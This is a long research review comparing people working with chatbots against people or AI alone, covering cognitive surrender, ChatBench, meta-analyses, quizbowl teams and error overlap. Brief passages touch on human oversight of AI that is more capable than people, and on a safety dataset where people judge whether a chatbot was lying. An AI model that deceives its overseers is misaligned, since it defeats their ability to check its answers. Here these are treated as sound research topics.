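Shaw and Nave interpret their results as "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own thinking. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which people use the AI as a tool but still reason for themselves. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2 percent of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. They corrected it in 19.7 percent, which counted as offloading, and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 7.1 percent.

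This classification relies on the final answer, which doesn't show how much a person thought. Someone would count as having surrendered even if they worked carefully through the bat-and-ball question, made the usual mistake and then used the chatbot to check their answer.

Following the chatbot may also have been a sensible choice. A person who gets fewer than half of these questions right, and who knows from experience that ChatGPT is usually right about simple arithmetic, should expect to score higher by copying it. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback that would have corrected this expectation. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best strategy when the AI is more accurate.

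Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by choosing questions on which the chatbot was nearly always wrong. In their first two experiments, 36 and 44 percent of unaided responses were "I don't know" or similar, compared with 6 and 3 percent when people could ask the chatbot. They argue that relying on such a poor adviser can't be sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know it was a poor adviser, so trusting it could still have been reasonable.

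The best evidence for surrender comes from the people who received feedback. They could see that some of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet they still followed wrong advice 58 percent of the time when they consulted it. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken deference if people defer mainly because they think the AI is accurate. Deference did weaken, since people who received feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as the control group. They also had few chances to learn, because the chatbot was available on only six questions. A person who consulted it on half of them would have seen three answers, one or two of them wrong.

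## Free conversation about exam questions, and two meanings of synergy

Hidden instructions made the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments wrong about half the time. Testing how people cope with a chatbot's own mistakes requires letting them talk to an ordinary chatbot and also running it alone on the same questions. Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman did both for *ChatBench* (2025). They took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark that AI companies use to compare models, and collected 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer them with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

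Of the 396 questions, 228 are about mathematics, from elementary school to college level, 84 are about physics, and 84 ask for moral judgments about short scenarios. None are LSAT questions. An LSAT passage contains everything a reader needs, but someone who has forgotten how to solve an equation can't find the method in the question. People therefore have more to gain from a chatbot here, and less chance of spotting its errors by reading carefully.

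The main study had 650 paid participants. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents per correct answer on top of $5. On the nine chatbot questions, some participants went straight to the chat and others first gave their own answer, but everyone had to send at least one message per question. They couldn't copy and paste the question, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who is thinking of a question rather than reading it from a screen.

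The researchers also tested each model alone, asking each question 50 times in each of several formats. In the letter-only format, the prompt included five example questions with answers, and the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, the prompt gave the question and answer choices without instructions, and the model could reply at any length.

| Subject | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | With AI, straight to chat | With AI, own answer first |
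|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Elementary math | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| High school math | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| College math | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| *All 396 questions* | *58%* | *71%* | *87%* | *78%* | *78%* |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| Elementary math | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
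| High school math | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| College math | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |
| *All 396 questions* | *61%* | *39%* | *64%* | *69%* | *73%* |

The rows for all 396 questions weight each subject by its number of questions. The unaided scores differ between the two halves of the table because different people worked with each model.

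People with GPT-4o scored 20 points higher than people alone but 9 points lower than GPT-4o alone did in free text. They did significantly worse than the model in every subject except moral scenarios, where their lead of six or seven points could be due to chance.

People with Llama scored higher than either Llama alone or people alone, which is strong synergy. Most of their lead over Llama came from the moral scenarios, on which Llama was right only half the time. On those questions, they still scored lower than people without a chatbot. A person who copied Llama's answers in math and physics but ignored it on moral questions would have scored about 70 percent overall, close to what the real participants scored. Participants could therefore have achieved this result with only a sense of which subjects Llama was bad at, without being able to spot particular errors.

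### A letter or a written answer

If the researchers had tested GPT-4o by itself in just the letter-only format, they would have found the opposite result. GPT-4o would have scored 71 percent, and people working with it would have scored about seven points higher.

The format matters most in math. Suppose a question asks for the original price of a coat that costs $44 after a 20 percent discount and then 10 percent tax. Removing the tax gives $40, and undoing the discount gives $50. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, so if it writes down the $40, it can use that number in the next step. If it has to reply with only a letter, it must do both steps at once. On high school math, GPT-4o scored 49 percent with a letter and 85 percent in free text. On physics, where the questions are more about concepts than calculation, it scored 96 and 97 percent. On the moral scenarios, its score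 fell from 80 percent with a letter to 72 percent in free text.

Free text is the fairer baseline here, because it is closer to how people use a chatbot.

### How people lost points that GPT-4o would have earned

In the LSAT experiments with GPT-4o, participants could copy the question into the chat with a button, and they scored two or three percentage points below the chatbot alone. The gap in *ChatBench* is about three times as large, and much of it arose before the chatbot had given people a right answer to accept or reject.

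The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs. People still got these questions wrong in more than 300 conversations. GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36 percent of those conversations. It gave a wrong answer in 21 percent and no clear answer in 43 percent. (Another copy of GPT-4o sorted the conversations, so these figures are approximate.)

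The main cause seems to be what people typed. In 69 percent of these conversations, the person's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. Many asked something related but ambiguous, or left out information the chatbot needed. With the coat question, for example, a person might type "How do I find a price before a 20 percent discount?" and get a correct explanation that ignores the tax.

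The retention rate can therefore fall even if people accept everything the chatbot tells them. In these conversations, at most about a third of the lost points came from people rejecting or overlooking a right answer on their screens. A button that copied the exam question into the chat would probably have prevented many of the other losses.

Conversation also helped on some questions that the models nearly always missed. When people got such a question right, GPT-4o had given them the right answer 49 percent of the time and Llama 43 percent. In about a tenth of these successful conversations, the chatbot started with a wrong or unclear answer and later improved. When the chatbot never gave the right answer, people must have known it, worked it out or guessed it.

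### The gains of 29 and 23 points

Riedl and Weidmann used data from 667 people to estimate how much a chatbot helps and who benefits most. A simple comparison of scores can mislead if some people happened to get easier questions with the chatbot than without it. They dealt with this using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

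P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The same improvement in ability can raise the chance of success much more on hard questions than on easy ones. For example, if someone's ability is one unit higher with AI, their chance of success rises from 50 to 73 percent on a question that matches their solo ability, but only from 95 to 98 percent on a question three units easier.

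They found that working alone and working with a chatbot are distinct abilities, so people who do well alone aren't necessarily the best at using a chatbot. People with low solo ability gained the most from AI, but those with high solo ability still scored highest with it.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o, and 23 points higher with Llama, than people working alone. They call this synergy, but it is augmentation because the comparison is with people alone. Northeastern University's article about the study, *Want to get better at using AI?*, gives the models' solo scores, which are needed to compare the pairs with the AI. GPT-4o alone got 71 percent right and Llama 39 percent, while people alone got about 56 percent.

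These solo scores are strong evidence that the data come from *ChatBench*, where the letter-only scores average 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama. The models and exam subjects are also the same, and the number of participants is close to the 650 in *ChatBench*'s main study. If the data do come from *ChatBench*, Riedl and Weidmann's solo scores come from the format in which the models couldn't write out their reasoning.

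| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, estimated by adding the gains to 56% | 85% | 79% |
| People with AI, average in *ChatBench* | 78% | 69–73% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |

By either estimate, people with GPT-4o beat its letter-only score but not its free-text score. People with Llama beat both.

The estimates in the first row are higher than the actual averages, perhaps because the statistical model describes a typical person on a typical question. The average over all questions includes many that are so easy or so hard that a chatbot makes little difference.

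Llama scored 64 percent on these questions when it was allowed to answer in free text, slightly more than people did alone. But Riedl told Northeastern University that Llama seemed unable to answer them by itself and created synergy when combined with people. Much of this apparent synergy probably comes from comparing people who could read Llama's reasoning with a baseline without any reasoning.

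### Did people just copy the answers?

Someone who can't do high school math could gain a lot by copying GPT-4o's answers, without contributing anything. There is some evidence of this from a *ChatBench* pilot, in which people corrected their own wrong answers 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the chatbot's. A good explanation may have convinced them, but the chatbot would have got those questions right without their help.

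Riedl and Rosas reply in a 2026 paper defending the earlier study, which Riedl co-wrote. They look at the questions the AI couldn't solve alone and find that people did significantly better on them with the AI than without it. If people gained only by copying, they should have gained nothing on these questions, because there would be no right answer to copy. The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests a general skill at working with AI.

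This reply assumes that a chatbot that fails a question alone will also fail it in conversation, which is doubtful if "alone" means replying with a single letter. On high school math, GPT-4o got 51% of questions wrong in that format but only 15% wrong in free text. So it could have given people the right answer to most of the questions it seemed unable to solve as soon as they typed them in.

People may have copied the chatbot's answers even on questions it nearly always missed in free text, since it gave the right answer in almost half of the successful conversations about them. Copying could also explain the correlation, because people who describe a question fully and clearly will get better answers from the chatbot on both kinds of question, and can then copy them.

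Riedl and Rosas also note that people switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often on the hardest questions (31 to 38 percent of the time) than on the easiest (17 to 19 percent). Copying could produce the same pattern, because people have more wrong initial answers to replace on hard questions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a contribution. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy when a chatbot helps people express knowledge that they couldn't use alone. By the same reasoning, a person who gets a right answer from a chatbot by asking a good question has contributed something, even if they then copy the answer. This view is reasonable, and on questions that the chatbot gets wrong in free text, such a person does improve on its solo answer. But if pasting in the exam question would have worked just as well, the person's own question didn't improve the result.

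### Seeing the question from the chatbot's side

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the chatbot's replies also varied with how much perspective-taking a person showed from moment to moment.

In examples from Northeastern University, some participants forgot that the chatbot couldn't see their screens and began by asking it to help them answer "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others said they were bad at math and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

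This fits well with how people lost points in *ChatBench*. If the usual problem is an incomplete question, people who keep in mind what the chatbot hasn't been told should get fewer questions wrong that it would have answered correctly alone. That would raise their retention rate and bring their scores closer to the chatbot's, but it wouldn't by itself make them higher. The skill would also matter less to someone who can paste in the whole question, as the LSAT participants could.

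Riedl and Rosas go further and argue that people with no theory of mind would get no benefit from AI. Their estimate of that benefit is close to zero (−0.07) but very uncertain, with a range from −0.84 to 0.70. For comparison, they estimate a benefit of 0.80 on the questions the AI couldn't solve alone. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit even for people with no theory of mind.

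### An earlier chatbot that people did beat

The best evidence that people can outperform a chatbot by talking to it comes from a study of an older, weaker model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) examined how people could supervise an AI that is better than they are at a task but still unreliable. The researchers gave people an early Anthropic chatbot and asked them to get answers they could trust.

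One group answered MMLU questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY data set, with a five-minute limit per question. That isn't enough time to read the whole story, but the chatbot had the full text.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, letter only | 57.2% | 59.2% |
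| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In the best solo method, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model picked the most promising attempt. People working with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than this method on both tests, so the answer format can't explain their lead.

Each group had only five people, and the researchers dropped one from each for scoring far higher alone than the others (84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY). Dropping them makes the benefit of working with the chatbot look larger. It probably didn't inflate the lead that people with the chatbot had over the chatbot alone, because people who score that high by themselves would likely do well with help too.

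The four remaining people in each group answered the same 100 questions with the chatbot, while the researchers ran the chatbot alone on the full question sets, so the people may have had slightly easier questions. On the most cautious assumption, the uncertainty from using only 100 questions is about four points, and the lead on each test is a little more than twice that.

The participants also worked very differently from most of those in the LSAT experiments. They earned at least $20 an hour and saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn what worked. On MMLU, they found that they could usually trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it whether each answer choice was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that its earlier replies wouldn't influence the next one. Bowman and colleagues suggest that researchers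 could automate methods like these, which would remove some of the participants' lead over the chatbot alone.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. In the transcripts, people did best on questions where they didn't use the chatbot, and they sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on questions they got right (4.5). This pattern is only suggestive, because people would also talk longer about hard questions if they were checking the chatbot carefully.

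That strategy could explain the lead. If people's errors on MMLU were unrelated to the chatbot's, at least one of the two, person or chatbot, would be right on about 85 percent of questions. The actual score of 75.4 percent is halfway between that and the chatbot's best solo score. But the strategy stops working once the chatbot can answer nearly every question the person can.

It can't explain the result on QuALITY, because people hadn't read the stories. The QuALITY transcripts showed no clear link between the length of the conversation and the accuracy of the answer. Participants described asking the chatbot for a quotation that contained the answer, then searching the story to check it. This is much quicker than reading the story, and it can expose a wrong answer even if the participant doesn't know the right one.

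Recchia and colleagues then tried free conversation on questions about law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. The questions would be very hard for people to answer alone, and each had two possible answers. The 192 participants could discuss them with GPT-3.5. The chatbot alone was right 75 percent of the time, while people who only talked to it were right 69 percent of the time. Another group also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers and scored 73 percent, not significantly different from the chatbot alone.

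## What hundreds of experiments find on average

People who talked to Llama or to an early Anthropic chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone, while people who used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 usually scored lower. Any of these results may partly reflect the questions, the participants or how the researchers ran the baseline. A meta-analysis averages many experiments, so the peculiarities of each one matter less. Vaccaro and colleagues published one in 2024, mostly on AI systems older than today's chatbots, and another in October 2026 on generative AI. In both, people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

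### How the averaging works

The researchers convert each result into an effect size and take a weighted average. In the simplest version, a result gets the weight

w = 1/(v + τ²)

where *v* is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people, and τ² measures how much the true effect differs between experiments. If every experiment had the same true effect, τ² would be zero, and an experiment with two groups of 200 people (*v* = 0.01) would count ten times as much as one with two groups of 20 (*v* = 0.1).

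The results of experiments on people and AI vary a lot, however. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated τ² at 1.19 in 2024, which is much larger than either value of *v*, so the large experiment would get only about 1.08 times as much weight as the small one. The pooled figure is therefore close to a plain average, in which a small experiment on X-rays counts nearly as much as a large one on hotel reviews.

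Many experiments also produce several effect sizes. If researchers compare four assisted groups with the same unaided group, and the unaided group happens to do badly, all four effect sizes will be too high. The model allows for this by treating results from the same experiment as related.

### The 2024 results

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

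On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (0.07 to 0.39 lower). If scores varied as much as they did among the first group of ChatGPT users on the twenty LSAT problems, people with an AI would answer 1.8 more questions correctly than people alone, and 0.7 fewer than the better of the person or the AI alone.

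The −0.23 measures strong synergy, which compares the pair with the person or the AI, whichever performs better alone. The paper's supplement also compares the pair with just the AI.

| Who was better alone | Effect sizes | Pair compared with people alone | Pair compared with the AI alone | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
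| *All* | *370* | *+0.64* | *+0.30* | *−0.23* |

(Each column comes from a separate model, so figures for the same comparison, such as −0.53 and −0.54, can differ slightly.)

On average, pairs scored somewhat higher than the AI alone, though the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62 and just includes zero. That average is misleading for chatbots because it depends on the 121 cases in which people were already better than the AI and beat it easily. For chatbots on LSAT questions, the relevant row is usually the one for stronger AIs, where pairs scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone. The ChatGPT users on the LSAT problems, at −0.23 and −0.14, did better than that row's average.

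In one set of experiments, researchers gave people from the same pool the same kind of advice on different tasks, from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so this judgment mattered a great deal.

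A small part of the overall loss may come from how the baseline is chosen. When two parties are about equally good, chance decides which has the higher average, so using the higher one as the baseline tends to set it too high. If each average had an uncertainty of 0.1 standard deviations, this would raise the baseline by about 0.06, which is too little to explain a loss of 0.54.

### Choosing an answer or creating something

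Vaccaro and colleagues also separated decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they write or make something. On decision tasks, people working with AI did worse on average than the better solo performer (−0.27, from 336 effect sizes). On creation tasks they did better (+0.19), but that gain came from only 34 effect sizes and wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006).

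They suggest that creation tasks suit people working with AI because these tasks often combine an idea, which a person may supply, with routine detail, which an AI can fill in. But on most decision tasks, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer, and the person has to pick one.

An LSAT question is a decision task, but the average for decision tasks combines very different results. Yes-or-no tasks showed a loss of 0.53 and numerical estimates a loss of 0.81. Tasks with several categories, which are closest to a multiple-choice question, showed a small gain of 0.11 that could be due to chance. The number of options may have little to do with this difference. Pairs scored 0.87 higher than the AI alone on the tasks with several categories, which suggests that many of those tasks used an AI that was weaker than people.

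### How much the experiments disagree

The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 describes only the uncertainty in the average loss. Effects varied far more between individual experiments, with a τ² of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects followed a bell curve centered on −0.23, most would lie between −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42 percent would be positive.

Among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and AI together beat the better of the two working alone in 140 (44 percent) and beat the AI alone in 165 (52 percent). Some of those wins were luck. Still, the average is of little use for predicting how a particular person will do with a particular AI, and it helps considerably more to know which of them is better alone.

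### The 2026 update on generative AI

For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do nearly all the work. The agents followed citations from one paper to the next, read 15,495 titles and abstracts, examined 2,403 papers in full and extracted numbers from 420. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so its results will change as new studies appear. The October 26, 2026 run produced 1,955 effect sizes.

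People with generative AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.52 to −0.18), or about one question out of twenty on the LSAT scale used above. The 2024 analysis found differences in the same directions, and its studies hardly overlap with these, so this is close to an independent repetition.

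In the older data, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues read as a possible sign of progress. The more recent studies of generative AI don't continue that rise. Perhaps the stronger AI systems outperformed people by a wider margin. On decision tasks in the update, the AI alone did significantly better than people alone.

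The gain and the loss come from different sets of experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that had tested the AI alone in their 2024 analysis. In the update, only 54 of 451 experiments had done so. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they suspect it will win, or when it can finish the task without help, such as an exam. In either case, the 54 experiments would show losses more often than the other 397 would have if they had tested it too. The 54 are probably a better guide to tests with right answers than to office work, where people may give the AI only part of a job.

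About 94 percent of the variation in these experiments' synergy results comes from differences between the experiments rather than chance differences between participants. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the average loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). It is therefore more certain that there is a loss than how large it is.

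The estimated gain over unaided people, 0.53, may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find no effect. A standard test detected this pattern for the gain but not clearly for the loss (p = 0.098).

### Can AI agents extract the numbers reliably?

A mistake in copying data from a paper can greatly distort an effect size. Papers often report the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, but a meta-analysis needs the standard deviation. With 100 people per group, using the standard error by mistake makes the effect look ten times too large.

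Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a model from a different company to check 30 more. Its decisions matched 90 percent of those about titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but as many as one in ten of all the papers could still contain one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were small and that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

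*Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which eight language models took less than an hour combined to extract data that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. The models in *AutoAnalysis* are newer and probably better, but they are still more likely to make mistakes when interpreting how people and an AI worked together than when copying a number from a table.

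### Does dividing the work help?

In the update, synergy was higher in experiments that divided the work between people and the AI, for example by giving them different parts of the task (p = 0.031).

The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and each divided the work differently. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. These assessments were 93 percent accurate, compared with 87 percent for the AI alone and 75 percent for the therapists alone. In another, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the AI alone and 67 percent for people alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than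 summaries people wrote by themselves.

Neither these examples nor the average shows that dividing the work *causes* synergy, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to divide the work or not. Researchers probably divide a task when some parts suit the person and others suit the AI, and such a task might favor a partnership under any arrangement. Researchers who divided the work may also have designed their experiments more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

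The result could also be due to chance, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. At least one of seven unrelated features would reach p = 0.031 by luck about one time in five.

A person and a chatbot can divide little of the work on a single LSAT question, because the passage is short and everything depends on the same argument. It would be more natural to divide the questions between them, as with the images, but that requires knowing in advance which questions the chatbot is likely to miss.

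### Do people need a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments never told people when the AI was wrong, which they need to learn to use it well. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer as they went along.

They reanalyzed the 370 effect sizes according to whether participants got this feedback and whether the AI explained its answers.

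| Experiments | Synergy with feedback | Synergy without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| AI gave explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The evidence for the difference in the first row is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback has an effect as if it has none. When the AI gave explanations, that ratio was 21, which is strong evidence. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how far to trust them.

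However, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The +0.30 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48 and rests on 24 effect sizes from at most four studies. One of these studies, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions and reviews, seems to supply more than a third of the results with feedback. People and the AI performed about equally well in that experiment, which could have produced the synergy even without feedback.

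Berger and colleagues checked for confusions of this kind by adding the other features of the studies to the analysis one at a time. The effect of feedback had the same direction in all 12 models. But none of the 74 studies gave feedback to only some participants in order to compare them with the rest. The version published in September 2026 is more cautious, and its title calls human learning "understudied but promising" instead of crucial. Berger and colleagues write there that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can show whether it causes synergy.

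They also looked at three data sets that recorded every answer. Over time, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. This would narrow the gap when people score below the AI alone, but to beat it, they would have to learn which of its answers to reject. Shaw and Nave's participants learned this to some extent when they got both money and feedback, but the errors were planted and the AI was wrong half the time.

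### Trivia teams that beat their AI teammates

A more recent experiment gave people many advantages that the typical study leaves out. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a team trivia game, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team had up to three people and two AIs. On the questions that tested collaboration, the people first agreed on an answer by themselves. Then they saw both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence figures, and discussed what to submit.

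| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs, chosen for each question | 77.6% |
| At least one right answer among the people and the AIs | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6 percent is a demanding baseline because it counts a question as correct if either AI got it right. No one could reach it by choosing between the two AIs without already knowing the answers. The teams still scored four points higher, even though the people were much weaker than the AIs on average. Most of that lead came from the 3.6 percent of questions that the people had first answered correctly and both AIs had answered wrong. Teams also found some right answers that neither the people nor the AIs had given at first, and these outnumbered the right answers they discarded.

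The design differs from one person working with one chatbot in ways that probably helped. Two AIs can disagree, which warns people that at least one of them is wrong. When the people were wrong at first, they kept their answer in only 0.7 percent of cases if both AIs had the right answer, compared with 6.2 percent if only one did. A second AI could also mislead people. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the people while the other gave the right one, and the people kept their wrong answer in 20 of them.

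The players were experts who could argue with one another, and they had several rounds to learn which AIs to trust. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. Good advice may also be easier to recognize in trivia than on a logic test, because a player who can't recall a name may know it's right on hearing it, whereas seeing the letter of an LSAT answer doesn't bring back a memory that could confirm it.

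The question writers also tried to make the questions hard for people and AIs in different ways, and built some rounds around known AI weaknesses. Ordinary exam questions give people fewer chances to improve on the AI's answers. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models.

Even against those models, the result depends on the baseline. The agents' solo accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. Teams had to take turns picking agents, so most played without the best one. The teams clearly beat the agents they had, but the best agent working alone would have come within about two points of the teams' average.

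## When a less accurate partner can still add something

The quizbowl players were right less often than either of their AI teammates, but they knew some answers that both AIs missed. Average scores can't show this because they don't record which questions each person or AI got right.

### Two people with the same score

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Ana and Ben each take the same test without help and get 60 right. Ana misses most of the questions the AI misses, while Ben gets most of them right.

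| Who is right | Ana and the AI | Ben and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 43 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 37 |
| Only the person | 2 | 17 |
| Neither | 18 | 3 |
| *Best possible score from choosing between their answers* | *82* | *97* |

A judge who always picked the right answer when either the AI or the person had it would score 82 with Ana and 97 with Ben. A third person who got only 30 questions right would be a better partner than Ana if the AI missed 15 of those 30.

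Ben also needs less skill than Ana to beat the AI. On 54 questions, either he or the AI is right, but not both, and he beats the AI if he picks the right answer on at least 38 of them (70 percent). Ana has only 24 questions like this and would have to pick correctly on 23 (96 percent).

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formula for this. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, the best possible score is *a* plus the share of questions that only the person gets right, which is

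h(1 − a) − C

where *C* is the error overlap, the share of questions both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Unrelated errors would put 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, of the questions in the "neither" row. Ana's overlap is therefore 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, which leaves her 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 to contribute. Ben's overlap is −0.05, so he can contribute 0.17.

Making an AI less accurate can improve the combined result if its errors then tend to offset people's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, had GPT-5 models forecast the results of 43 survey experiments that people had also forecast. The combined forecasts had about 3 percent less error than the human forecasts alone. When the researchers told the model to reason as a contrarian, its own error grew by nearly a quarter, but the combined forecasts had over 6 percent less error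 than the human ones. The model's errors now tended to run in the opposite direction to people's. Prompts rarely had this effect, though, and none did on a second set of forecasting questions.

### How much the errors overlap in practice

Shi and colleagues measured how much people's errors overlapped with AI models' errors on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was lying or a robot's plan was safe. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. It was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would score 78 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, the 12.7 percent would have been nearly 22 percent.

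People were still more useful partners for an AI than another AI would have been. Sonnet and Google's Gemini shared more of their errors with each other than either did with people. A perfect judge choosing between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9 percent on the test questions, compared with 78 or 79 percent when choosing between a person's answers and a model's.

People and a model also often missed the same questions on a reasoning test. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people had to infer the best explanation for something. They correctly answered 82.5 percent of the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 percent of those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. Their overall average of 78.8 percent implies that the model was right on about 89 percent of the questions. An average person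 could therefore have corrected the model on about 5 percent of all questions, compared with 8 percent if the person's errors had been unrelated to the model's.

These figures describe what a perfect judge could do. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, human answers, AI answers and confidence measures, with several rules for choosing whose answer to use. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone.

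### Eight ways a decision can turn out

Ana's and Ben's tables show only what they could contribute. To see what happens when people work with an AI, Campagner and colleagues also record the final decision. They write each case as three digits, for the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 101 means the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. The table gives the counts from two of their seven medical studies.

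| Pattern | Person at first | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 4 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 10 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 9 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 38 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 5 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 45 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 16 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 161 |

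If p101 is the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on, the pair beats the AI alone if and only if

p101 + p001 > p010 + p110

and beats the person alone if and only if

p011 + p001 > p100 + p110

Strong synergy requires meeting two conditions. The first is the break-even condition, and the second is the same comparison using the person's errors instead of the AI's. The X-ray study meets both (55 against 25 and 48 against 21). The MRI study fails the first (203 against 249) but meets the second (47 against 32).

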